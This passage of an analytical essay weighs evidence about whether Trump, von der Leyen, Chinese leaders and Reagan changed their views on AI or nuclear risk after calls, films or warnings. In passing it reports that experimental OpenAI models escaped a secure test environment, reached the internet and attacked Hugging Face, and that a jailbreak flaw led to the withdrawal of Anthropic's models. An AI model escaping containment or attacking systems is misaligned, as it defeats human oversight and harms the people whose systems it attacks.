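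The Washington Post and Politico reported on Sacks in more detail, and The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* summarises both accounts. According to the Post, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the staff secretary Will Scharf and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he indicated at first that he could accept it. Late on Wednesday night he began to object that the voluntary scheme could become compulsory in practice and that a later administration might abuse it. Politico, citing a senior White House official, reported that he called Trump on Thursday morning without telling anyone, including his own staff. Politico also reported that Sacks told Trump he feared voluntary review would work as a de facto licence and slow down new models.

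| Account | What stopped the signing | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Parts of the order threatened the lead over China | Trump himself, the same day |
| Axios | Trump dislikes regulation, and so does Sacks | One unnamed source |
| Semafor | Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House, with allies among its staff | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The Washington Post | The callers warned of delay; Sacks feared that review would become compulsory | Unnamed sources |
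| Politico | Sacks called Trump and raised the fear of a de facto licence | A senior White House official, among others |

The journalists agree that Sacks opposed the order by Thursday and spoke to Trump before the cancellation. The reason Trump gave resembles the callers' reported argument that review would make the country lose its lead. This is limited evidence that the callers influenced him, because he cites the race with China in nearly everything he says about AI and would probably have done so that day if nobody had called.

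Axios's source and Politico's official disagree about how much the calls mattered. By the first account, Trump was always likely to reject the order once somebody described it to him; by the second, he would have signed it that afternoon if one man had not intervened. Each version suits the person telling it. White House staff who had just had to turn company heads back in mid-flight would rather blame an outsider who went behind their backs. Axios's source, who talks scornfully about "doomers", presumably liked the result and would rather the public saw it as the president's own conviction than as a favour to billionaires.

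The timing supports the explanation that the calls led Trump to cancel. The White House sent out the invitations on Wednesday and cancelled on Thursday, so whatever Trump felt about regulation had not been enough to stop the event the day before. The calls are the only new event in any of the reports. Trump had less than a day to change his mind, whereas Biden had months in which a film or many other things could have influenced him. The calls changed Trump's willingness to sign a document, but no reporter describes him as worried about Mythos on Wednesday and calmer on Thursday. Somebody who was never very worried could have taken the same calls and made the same decision.

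Sacks is more likely to have changed his mind, though about the order rather than AI risk. He had left his post as the administration's AI and crypto chief in late March, but Kahn notes that he was still attending official briefings in May, and Axios still called him Trump's "AI adviser". Accounts from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg would help explain what happened between the briefing and Wednesday night. Neither Meta nor xAI, Musk's company, had responded to Axios's requests for comment when it published, so its article doesn't include either man's account of what he told the president.

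Reports soon attributed the remark about doomers to different people. Axios attributed it to "one source familiar", The Decoder to a government official and Lennett, on 2 June, to Sacks himself. Frazier and Rozenshtein kept the attribution to "one source". The difference matters because, coming from Sacks, the phrase would express the view of the most important caller, whereas from an unidentified source it is somebody's opinion of the order. Something similar happened to Bruce Reed's joke about the Tom Cruise film, and in both cases a reader can quickly see the change by checking the first report.

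### Twelve days later

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. Lennett compared it with the May draft and found the two nearly identical, down to an opening boast about refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The revised order kept the Treasury's clearinghouse, the NSA's classified tests and the clause against licensing. Lennett identifies one change, a cut in the period of early access from 90 days to 30.

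Comparing the two versions of the order is one way to check the accounts of the calls, since an objection that really moved Trump should have changed the second version. The complaint about delay did. The window became 30 days, which looks like a compromise, since some companies had wanted it cut to 14, according to The Decoder. Sacks's fear about later administrations changed nothing, though it is hard to see how it could have, because the draft already ruled out compulsory licensing and any future president can replace an executive order. So the revision fits Trump's own explanation, that the order slowed the industry down, somewhat better than it fits the worry that Politico attributed to Sacks.

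Axios later credited Bessent with helping to get the order "across the finish line". Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing between the two versions, thought Trump might be tempted to adopt the kind of AI populism Bannon was urging because his poll numbers were falling. A poll published the day after the cancellation suggested this would appeal to Republican voters, 79% of whom wanted the government to test models before release and 87% of whom wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the existential risks of AI, commissioned the poll and had an interest in the results, but Kahn mentions other polls with broadly similar results.

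Trump's decisions are much easier to explain if his opinion of AI risk, whatever it was, did not change and the order became acceptable once it took two months less of the companies' time. If his beliefs about risk had been driving his decisions, he would have had to become less afraid of AI on the night of 20 May and more afraid again by 2 June, which nobody has suggested.

According to Ropes & Gray, the signed order directs help with cyber defence towards operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". In April, Vance reportedly named nearly the same potential victims to company heads. The phrase suggests that this concern survived the lobbying and made it into the order. But presidents rarely write their own orders, so the phrase is far better evidence of the drafters' views than of Trump's.

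People outside the government disagreed about how much the order did. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and suspected that the voluntary part was not really voluntary. Events over the next two weeks supported Thierer's view, though they had little to do with the order itself.

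### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

In June, Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor, warned the administration about a flaw in Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable. Amazon's researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get around the safeguards that stop them from helping with harmful requests. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent before any other official, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

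On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "at the direction of President Trump". Lutnick told him to resolve the problem fast and to expect a letter imposing export controls, which are legal limits on what a company may supply to foreigners. Amodei read the letter that night and realised the company could comply only by taking the models down. When he called Lutnick back, Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

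Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the flaw. Specialists at CAISI and the NSA were not satisfied and asked for more changes. One agency head after another then approved the new version, and the models came back on 1 July.

Three weeks before the call to Amodei, Trump had refused to sign a voluntary scheme because it might hinder the American lead. His government then removed what Axios called the world's most powerful models from the internet for most of a month. Anthropic's customers lost access to its main products, allies complained, and a rival country had time to catch up. The withdrawal did the government more harm than most speeches do, and an administration that thought the danger of AI hacking was imaginary would have had good reasons to leave the models alone. In that respect the withdrawal resembles Bessent's urgent meeting with the banks,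 on a larger scale.

But much of the burden fell on Anthropic, which many of the officials disliked. The Pentagon was still in dispute with the company over the military's use of its software, and an official who wanted to teach it a lesson would have had little to lose by imposing the export controls. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, which makes it harder to explain why only Anthropic received such a letter. Kahn had noticed in May that officials were watching Mythos much more closely than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. However, dislike of Anthropic does not explain why, by the time Mythos returned, OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was also on hold while OpenAI held daily technical talks with the government.

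Amazon's motives are similarly mixed. It acted against its own financial interest by reporting a flaw in a product it had invested in, which suggests it was sincere. But it also builds its own models. And since other experts disputed how serious the flaw was, Amazon's warning was weaker evidence of danger than the flaws Mythos had found in other people's software.

Many officials were involved. Bessent passed on the warning, Lutnick sent the letter, and both stood beside Trump at that month's G7 summit, where allies were calling for common safety standards. Cairncross, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA all joined the technical talks. One of Axios's sources said that far more agencies took part than a single technical problem should have needed. Several of these agencies had spent May arguing over who would run the testing of AI models, and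 each now had a chance to show that it should be involved. Some of the officials were surely worried about hackers, though others may have been worried about being left out.

The account of Trump's role rests on the phrase about his direction. Suppose, as an illustration, that there was a 20% chance that he had become more worried about AI-enabled hacking since May, and that he was twice as likely to order the withdrawal if he had, a ratio of 2. The withdrawal would then raise the chance to 33%, or by about 3 decibels on Fairfield and Charman's scale. A reader who thinks Trump would have needed real alarm to act against an American company can use a higher ratio, while one who thinks he approved whatever Bessent and Lutnick brought him should use a ratio close to 1.

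Sacks had reportedly warned that voluntary review would turn into a licence. In practice, the government used export controls to stop two models and delay their return until its own specialists approved them. That power existed before the order and did not depend on it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something close to this in May, more than a fortnight before Lutnick's call. They argued that without a settled process the government would act case by case through back channels, and that an administration responding to a crisis in a hurry would overreach.

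### "I am the Hoax Buster"

Trump's fullest statements on AI risk came in September, after people inside the leading companies began to warn publicly that their work could end in human extinction. Two Anthropic researchers, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned, did so in the second week of the month. Amodei then asked the leading companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that experimental models had escaped from a secure test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code.

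Reporters asked Trump on 13 September, at his golf course in Doonbeg, Ireland, whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. In the Reuters report *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, Erickson and Halpin (2026) quote him as replying "We could put guardrails", but that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He added that "whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press version, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, has "whoever wins with AI wins" and "negative" without "very". These differences are trivial, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single word of an improvised answer. Stanciuc also reports that Trump had dismissed fears of extinction three days earlier, as he left Dallas. He had therefore taken his position before Amodei, Altman and Musk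 spoke, and their intervention did not change it.

He went much further the next day. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, in one of six posts reported by the news agency AFP and carried in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He meant the claim that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", which he thought even wilder than the investigations into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president with a high IQ. In the same post, quoted at greater length in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), he added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!", a power his Commerce Department had demonstrated in June.

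These posts are poor evidence of what Trump privately believes. The warnings had sent share prices down, opposition to data centres had become a major issue in the midterm elections, and President Xi Jinping of China was due at the White House the following week. Trump therefore had nearly as much reason to sound confident if he was frightened as if he was not. The posts also concern a machine that seizes power and robots that march into cities, while the order and the June withdrawal concerned hackers. Someone can laugh at the first danger and act against the second without contradicting himself, as Vance did later in the month.

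Musk's position allows a better test of the May story. In May he had reportedly helped to talk Trump out of a voluntary review, and in September he was asking for a slowdown. If Trump took his view of AI risk from callers like Musk, one would expect at least some movement when Musk changed sides, but there was none in public. The test is imperfect because Trump still had other advisers to agree with. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names Sacks and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as the people advising him at the time, and Huang and Zuckerberg were both playing down the danger. Even so, the result supports the claim of the source who told Axios that the president simply hates regulation, and it is evidence against any account in which Trump adopts the view of whoever called him last.

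Trump repeated the argument about foreign rivals and foreign control at the United Nations on 22 September. In *Trump*, an approving report for the conservative website RedState, Clark (2026) describes a speech in which he promised American leadership and rejected control of AI by "globalists".

Trump hosted the company heads for lunch on 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, that he promised that day to "never stifle" AI, which he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left. Vance and Bessent also attended, as did Amodei, fifteen days after the attack on him.

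Trump and the company leaders had an agreement by the afternoon. 정 (2026), in *트럼프, AI 기업 수장과 오찬...'백악관 SI 협약' 서명*, a report for the Korean site iNews24, lists the signatures that Trump published: his own and those of Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies agreed to check with outside auditors that their systems behave as intended, and to tighten internal controls so that AI does not break into other systems. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump calling the accord "morally binding" and predicting that the companies would be "policing each other". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes him describing it as "almost like a constitution". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The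 Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Within sixteen days, Trump said that guardrails were possible, that the country needed none except himself, and that he had just signed a kind of safeguard. The accord's terms are weak evidence that the warnings had persuaded him. They placed no burden on the government and included things some of the companies had already offered. Amodei, for example, had committed Anthropic to outside evaluators before the lunch. Trump continued to rule out new federal rules, on the grounds that the Justice Department and the FBI could already deal with wrongdoing. A president who thought the risks small and wanted the subject off the front pages before an election would be likely to sign such an accord, but a worried president who couldn't bring himself to regulate might have signed it too.

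Trump's vocabulary changed more than his policy did that autumn. He instructed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by 9 October he was calling anyone who used the old term "the enemy", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*. The instruction binds only the agencies. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person, which is what Coxon and others fear. Trump uses it as a grander name for existing products, so the sharp rise of the word in his speeches in the autumn of 2026 does not reflect concern about such systems.

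The Republicans did badly in the November midterm elections, after a campaign in which voters' anger about data centres played a part. Porter's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (2026), in the Daily Beast, which is critical of Trump, reported that he still praised the "riches" AI would bring and lectured "foolish" leaders. On 9 November, RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать* (2026) reported him as saying that the risks of AI were exaggerated and that people could control them. RIA Novosti is a Russian state agency and was translating, so its wording deserves caution. If it is accurate, the statement is milder than "hoax", because a risk that people can control is still a risk.

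A little over a week later, Cash (2026) wrote in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* that Trump had moved on to "superior intelligence" and was presenting himself as its indispensable guardian. Cash, a critic, reads this as a claim to personal power. Cash's account also fits the 14 September post about the high-IQ president, in which Trump said that AI was safe with him, not that it was harmless.

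Trump kept all this up after the election, which is modest evidence that he meant it, since a politician who only followed the polls would have begun to sound worried by then. The evidence is only modest because he had also tied himself to the industry's success. The growing economy depended on AI investment, and the company heads were at his table. Those interests would have kept him saying the same things whatever he privately believed.

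## Changes in official language without an insider's story: the European Commission and China

The stories about Biden, Sunak, Vance and Trump all depend on people who were in the room, or knew somebody who was, and talked to a reporter. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and China's leaders have also changed how they talk about AI, but no aide has publicly described a film, meeting or phone call that prompted the change. The evidence is published text: speeches, the Commission's reply to a request for documents, and an essay in a Communist Party journal. Anyone can check the wording of these texts, unlike that of a remark in the Oval Office, but it is much harder to tell whose beliefs they express, because leaders seldom write their own.

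### Von der Leyen on extinction, then on investment

The European Commission drafts the European Union's laws. In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered on 13 September, its president told the European Parliament not to underestimate "the very real threats" from AI. She then read out in full the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed in May.

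She attributed the sentence to the developers, academics and experts who had signed it, and did not say that she agreed. Biden had similarly passed on scientists' fears to the Air Force cadets. She did say in her own voice that AI was moving faster than its developers had anticipated and that the window for guiding it was narrowing. She proposed an international panel on AI that would include technology companies as well as scientists, modelled on the IPCC, the body that summarises climate science for governments.

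Critics saw the speech as a success for industry lobbying. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that Commission documents as late as 2021 listed only proven risks and never societal collapse, and that von der Leyen praised the American companies' voluntary rules "a few seconds" after quoting the statement. The first point helps show that the 2023 wording was new. The second is wrong. About 350 words, or two or three minutes of speaking, separate the two passages, and in between she urged Parliament to adopt the AI Act, a binding law, as soon as possible. AlgorithmWatch also credits the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it.

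The *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February 2025, did not repeat the word "extinction". Near the beginning, von der Leyen said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." She said AI had to be safe and called the AI Act good for business, but most of the speech was about investment and the use of AI in industry. She disagreed that Europe was late to a race in which the United States and China had already got ahead, and wanted it to build on its own strengths instead of copying others. She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment and promised to cut red tape.

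Three months later, on 20 May, she stated the forecast as her own in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference 2025*. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

Von der Leyen made the remark while arguing for more freedom to move funds within the EU budget. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time and had committed 90% of the current one from the start. She used AI as an example of how badly planners can misjudge the future, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves, and did not mention any danger from AI in that passage. Somebody who believed both the extinction warning and the new forecast ought to have been more alarmed in 2025 than in 2023, since the hazard was now expected a quarter of a century sooner. Her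 public language instead became less alarmed. The remark is therefore evidence of how soon the Commission expected powerful AI, but it is almost no evidence of whether von der Leyen had become more or less worried about it.

### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used the EU's access-to-documents rules to ask what the sentence was based on. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reported that the Commission eventually supplied its sources, which were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

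On 10 November 2025, the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the Commission's statement on AI. The letter first had 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). An extract in peberanek's Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) says the Commission made the disclosure only after "a lengthy process" and calls the executives' forecasts marketing statements driven by profit and ideology.

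The forecasts were public. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) had quoted Amodei as saying that AI able to match or outperform people "could come as early as 2026", the year that the May speech called "next year". Altman had written that systems pointing towards such AI were "coming into view". Fortune also reported that many researchers considered such claims marketing spin, and that the predictions helped to justify enormous spending.

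The "some" in the Paris speech probably referred to these three men, or people like them. By May the Commission had dropped the attribution and written "we". Staff routinely make such changes to speeches, often just to shorten a sentence, but to outsiders it can look as though a leader has been persuaded.

An interview would probably not have revealed this. If asked in November where the line came from, an aide could truthfully have said that the president consults widely. A request for documents asks for the material itself and gets a written reply, and a requester who is refused can go to the European Ombudsman or to court. What the reply leaves out is also informative, because if the Commission had relied on a survey of researchers or a report by its own scientists, it would have had every reason to put that first.

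The same arithmetic used for Lind's memo applies here, again with invented numbers. The starting probability that the line rested mainly on the executives is 50%. The chance of a reply naming three executives and no independent scientist is perhaps 80% if it did, and perhaps 5% if the line rested on independent research. The ratio is 16, which raises the probability from 50% to about 94%. This is strong evidence of where the line came from, but weaker evidence about von der Leyen, who may never have seen the quotations.

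The account of the disclosure comes mainly from the ICCL and its allies, who had an interest in making the Commission look credulous. But when the Commission had a chance to correct them, it defended the speech on other grounds. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only "saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". This is a fair summary of the argument about the budget, but it fits poorly with the words "we expect".

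The critics also exaggerated the remark. Von der Leyen said AI would "approach" human reasoning, but MLex summarized her as saying it would reach that level, and Combs describes a statement about superintelligence, which von der Leyen did not mention. The three executives' forecast may still be accurate, even though they are interested parties.

Shrishak and Birhane found similar language elsewhere in the Commission's work. According to its AI Continent plan, the next generation of models is expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The repetition suggests that the idea had spread among the staff who draft such papers, but it doesn't show whether the president took the idea from her staff or they took it from her. The Irish Times (2026) reported that von der Leyen has concentrated decisions within her own team of advisers, so her speeches probably reflect the thinking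 of her own circle more closely than most Commission documents do.

### Where document requests fall short

A request for documents can only turn up records that an institution has kept and admits to having. When a New York Times journalist asked for the text messages von der Leyen exchanged with the chief executive of Pfizer during the pandemic, the Commission said it did not have them. Law Society of Ireland's *Commission ‘failed to explain’ Pfizer texts stance* (2025) reported that an EU court annulled that decision in May 2025. The court found that the Commission had given no plausible explanation for not finding the messages, according to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*. In response to a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman, about a text from a head of state to von der Leyen, the Commission said it had switched on disappearing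 messages in the Signal app to prevent leaks. If Altman or Amodei had changed von der Leyen's mind by text message, a request might well have found nothing.

The Commission receives about 700 requests a year and releases something in response to nearly 80% of them, according to a spokesman quoted in the Irish Times, though journalists who cover Brussels complain that it has become more reluctant to release material.

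It also matters when the material was compiled. Notes that a speechwriter made in May would be a contemporaneous record, whereas a list of quotations that an official put together in the summer to answer the ICCL would be a post-hoc account. The press coverage does not establish which of these the ICCL received. The second is a real possibility, because the ICCL also complained to the Ombudsman that a Commission reply to an access request contained at least one link generated with ChatGPT. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* does not connect that reply with the budget speech, but a chatbot-generated link in any such reply would suggest that somebody had looked for support after the event.

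### Chinese leaders on brakes and control

Outsiders have no equivalent way to see inside the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people who run the Chinese Communist Party. They rely on the speeches that the Party chooses to publish.

At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology, compared AI to a car whose driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. On 25 April the Politburo held a study session on AI, a closed meeting where an expert lectures the members. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, said at the session that AI brought unprecedented opportunities for development as well as unprecedented risks and challenges. 张's opinion article in the Global Times, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, treats this line as guidance for the whole field. According to the official summary, China should also build systems for technical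 monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

Both men presented safety as something that lets development go faster. Neither said what the worst outcome might be.

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, published a more explicit article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (2026) lists deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. More alarming still, Qing writes, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

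*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also mentions a translation problem. Some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of progress in AI, while English-speaking researchers mean a process in which AI rapidly builds better AI. The choice of reading changes the mechanism behind the warning about survival, but not the warning itself.

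### Reading a Party journal

Readers of such texts start with the rank of the outlet. *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and an article there carries more weight than one in the *Global Times*, a newspaper that prints plenty of opinion. They also look at who signed the article. "Qing Yuan" appears without a post or an institution, and Party publications often use collective pen names for articles by an editorial department. If this is one, the essay is closer to an institutional view than a professor's essay would be, but further from Xi's own view than a speech under his name. Then they compare the wording with earlier texts. A drafter who copies the leader's stock phrases takes no risk, whereas a new phrase on a sensitive subject means that somebody chose it and somebody senior allowed it.

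| Text | Whose words | Closest it comes to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Davos speech, January 2025 | Ding, vice premier | AI needs working brakes |
| Study session, April 2025 | Xi | Unprecedented risks; keep AI controllable |
| *Red Flag Manuscripts*, June 2026 | Yang Jianlei, an invited scholar | Fear of machines replacing people is a confusion |
| World AI Conference, July 2026 | Xi | Strengthen awareness of risk; keep AI safe and controllable |
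| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | "Qing Yuan" | Models show signs of escaping constraints; possible threat to human survival |

The June row comes from another Party journal, which shares *Qiushi*'s website. In it, Yang Jianlei (2026) called AI a tool of production without consciousness or values of its own, and warned that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement. Five months is a short time for doctrine to change, so it seems more likely that the Party lets its journals print both opinions. If so, the November essay may show that the alarming view had become acceptable, but not that it had become the Party's position.

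Xi's own language changed very little. A companion article on Qiushi's website summarises the four points of the July speech, and the point about risk repeats the vocabulary of April 2025. The most vivid warning appeared under the byline that is hardest to identify.

On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website ran a digest of the essay's first part that repeated the sentence about survival word for word. The digest copies the essay, so it isn't independent support, but editors who had received a complaint from above could easily have left the sentence out.

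The essay's recommendations are the strongest reason to doubt that it reports a leader's fear. Qing Yuan asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which is almost exactly Xi's list of April 2025. The fear of extinction was added nineteen months later to a programme that had not depended on it. The essay does not ask anyone to slow down, and it suggests that countries begin with subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate forecasting, public health and disaster relief. A writer who thought that frontier models were about to escape would be unlikely to start with those subjects.

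Diplomacy explains much of the rest, because a threat to all humanity strengthens the case for international cooperation through the United Nations. Right after the warning, Qing Yuan concludes that no single country can handle such risks alone, and so calls for a larger role for the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026. Qing Yuan also complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models, and attacks unnamed countries for export controls and for "small circles" that bypass the UN. Another of the website's digests reprints the passage on export controls and "small circles".

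The essay's timing is also consistent with a diplomatic motive. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the essay came out, and said the next day that they would do "some joint guardrails" on AI. China's record of the meeting gives little detail. However, *Qiushi* appears twice a month on a fixed schedule, so the mid-November date is weaker evidence of deliberate timing than it seems.

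An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes talk of AI risk as strategic narrative on all sides. According to the essay, Americans stress existential risk, which makes their companies both the danger and the indispensable partner. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthy AI, and China calls AI safety a global public good. Most of Qing Yuan's essay follows the Chinese narrative, but its sentence about survival fits the American one, as did the passage that von der Leyen read out in 2023. Such borrowed language is slightly better evidence of a real shift than the usual phrases, because a drafter who wanted only diplomatic effect could have used home-grown language.

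The wording may also have come from the news. Anthropic researchers gave their warnings in September, and a Global Times report, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026*, relayed them to Chinese readers within two days. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, wrote that Beijing had dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A government can accept that a danger exists and still reject a rival's remedy, which may explain the apparent conflict with what *Qiushi* published six weeks later. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in the same month that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

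The warning also has a domestic use. If technology companies' products might escape control, the Chinese state has a new reason to keep supervising those companies closely, and Chinese companies were talking openly that autumn about models that train their successors. But the essay contains too little about domestic regulation for this to be its main purpose.

The sentence about survival probably deserves a likelihood ratio of about 2 as evidence that China's top leaders had become more worried, the same as the illustrative ratio for Trump's part in the June withdrawal. A much higher ratio is hard to justify for a single sentence that serves so many other purposes.

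### Scientists close to the leadership

When commentators suggest who might have persuaded Xi, they usually name Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He and two Tsinghua colleagues, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Xi wrote to Yao about three weeks after it came out. In the published letter, Xi congratulated him on twenty years of teaching in China and did not discuss the dangers of AI. The letter shows that Xi respects Yao, but not whether he listens to him about AI risk.

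In January, ten months before the *Qiushi* essay, People's Daily (2026) published a discussion of superintelligence between a commentator and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The Party's main newspaper does not give such space to people it distrusts, but the discussion shows only that Zeng reached the paper's readers.

The best-documented contact with Xi is that of a less famous scientist, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The official announcement of the Politburo's April 2025 study session names him as the expert who explained AI to the members and offered proposals. It was published at the time by an organisation that had no need to flatter him, and it shows that he briefed Xi on the day Xi spoke of unprecedented risks. It does not report what Zheng said about those risks, and leaders' remarks at such sessions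 are normally prepared in advance.

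## Older stories of presidents moved by films and novels, checked against the archives

Historians can check much older stories in which a film or novel changes a president's mind, because archives have released many of the papers. Archival checks have cast doubt on many Cold War anecdotes. Torigian (2021) points out in *Article Review 1024* that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, probably never banged his shoe on a table at the United Nations. Two stories about Ronald Reagan and one about Bill Clinton are better supported. In each, the president did watch the film or read the book and reacted to it, but the evidence that this caused a policy is much weaker.

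### WarGames and the question to General Vessey

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on the evening of 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer of the American air defence command, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, was a family friend and had arranged the screening. The War Zone's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously* links the screening date to the Reagan Library's list of films the president saw.

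The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile. He put down his notes and told them the plot. The best-known account of what came next is by the journalist Fred Kaplan, in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, and in a New York Times article. According to Kaplan (2016), Reagan asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that the question set off a series of memos and studies. They ended 15 months later, in September 1984, when Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

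The scene holds up fairly well. The Reagan Library's *The Schedule of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) lists a meeting with senators on 8 June, which matches the date in the account. Lou Cannon, who had covered Reagan for the Washington Post, described the retelling of the plot in a 1991 biography. Kaplan added the exchange with Vessey 33 years after the event, drawing on interviews and the library's documents. The exact words should be treated with some caution because the interviews came so late, but there were many witnesses in the room, and by then nobody needed the story to promote a policy.

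New America's later account, *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction "directly influencing policy". But government work on computer security began well before the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, began warning in the late 1960s that outsiders could reach secrets stored on shared computers, and he led a Defense Department study of the problem that came out in 1970. President Carter issued a policy on protecting government telecommunications in 1977, which NSDD-145 replaced. In 1981 the Defense Department set up a computer security centre inside the NSA. Vessey probably could not have reported within a week that the problem was worse than the president thought if nobody had already been studying it.

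Ware also advised on the film's script, and *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War* (2016), a post on the forum MetaFilter, credits the accuracy of *WarGames* partly to his advice. So when Reagan repeated the plot to his generals, he was unknowingly passing on a warning that one of the Pentagon's own advisers had already given it.

The film may still have made a difference. Ware's warnings had circulated for more than a decade without reaching a president, as far as anyone has shown, and officials answer a president's question faster than an engineer's report. Reagan's question could have sped up the directive, or given the officials who wanted one an argument against those who didn't. The first memos in the series would help to show what role it played. If they mention the question, the first step in Kaplan's account holds. If they belong to a review that was already under way, the question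 was only one more reason to finish it.

### The Day After and the 1987 missile treaty

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983. Reagan had seen it six weeks earlier. The network's lawyers had sent the White House a copy on request, according to Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023).

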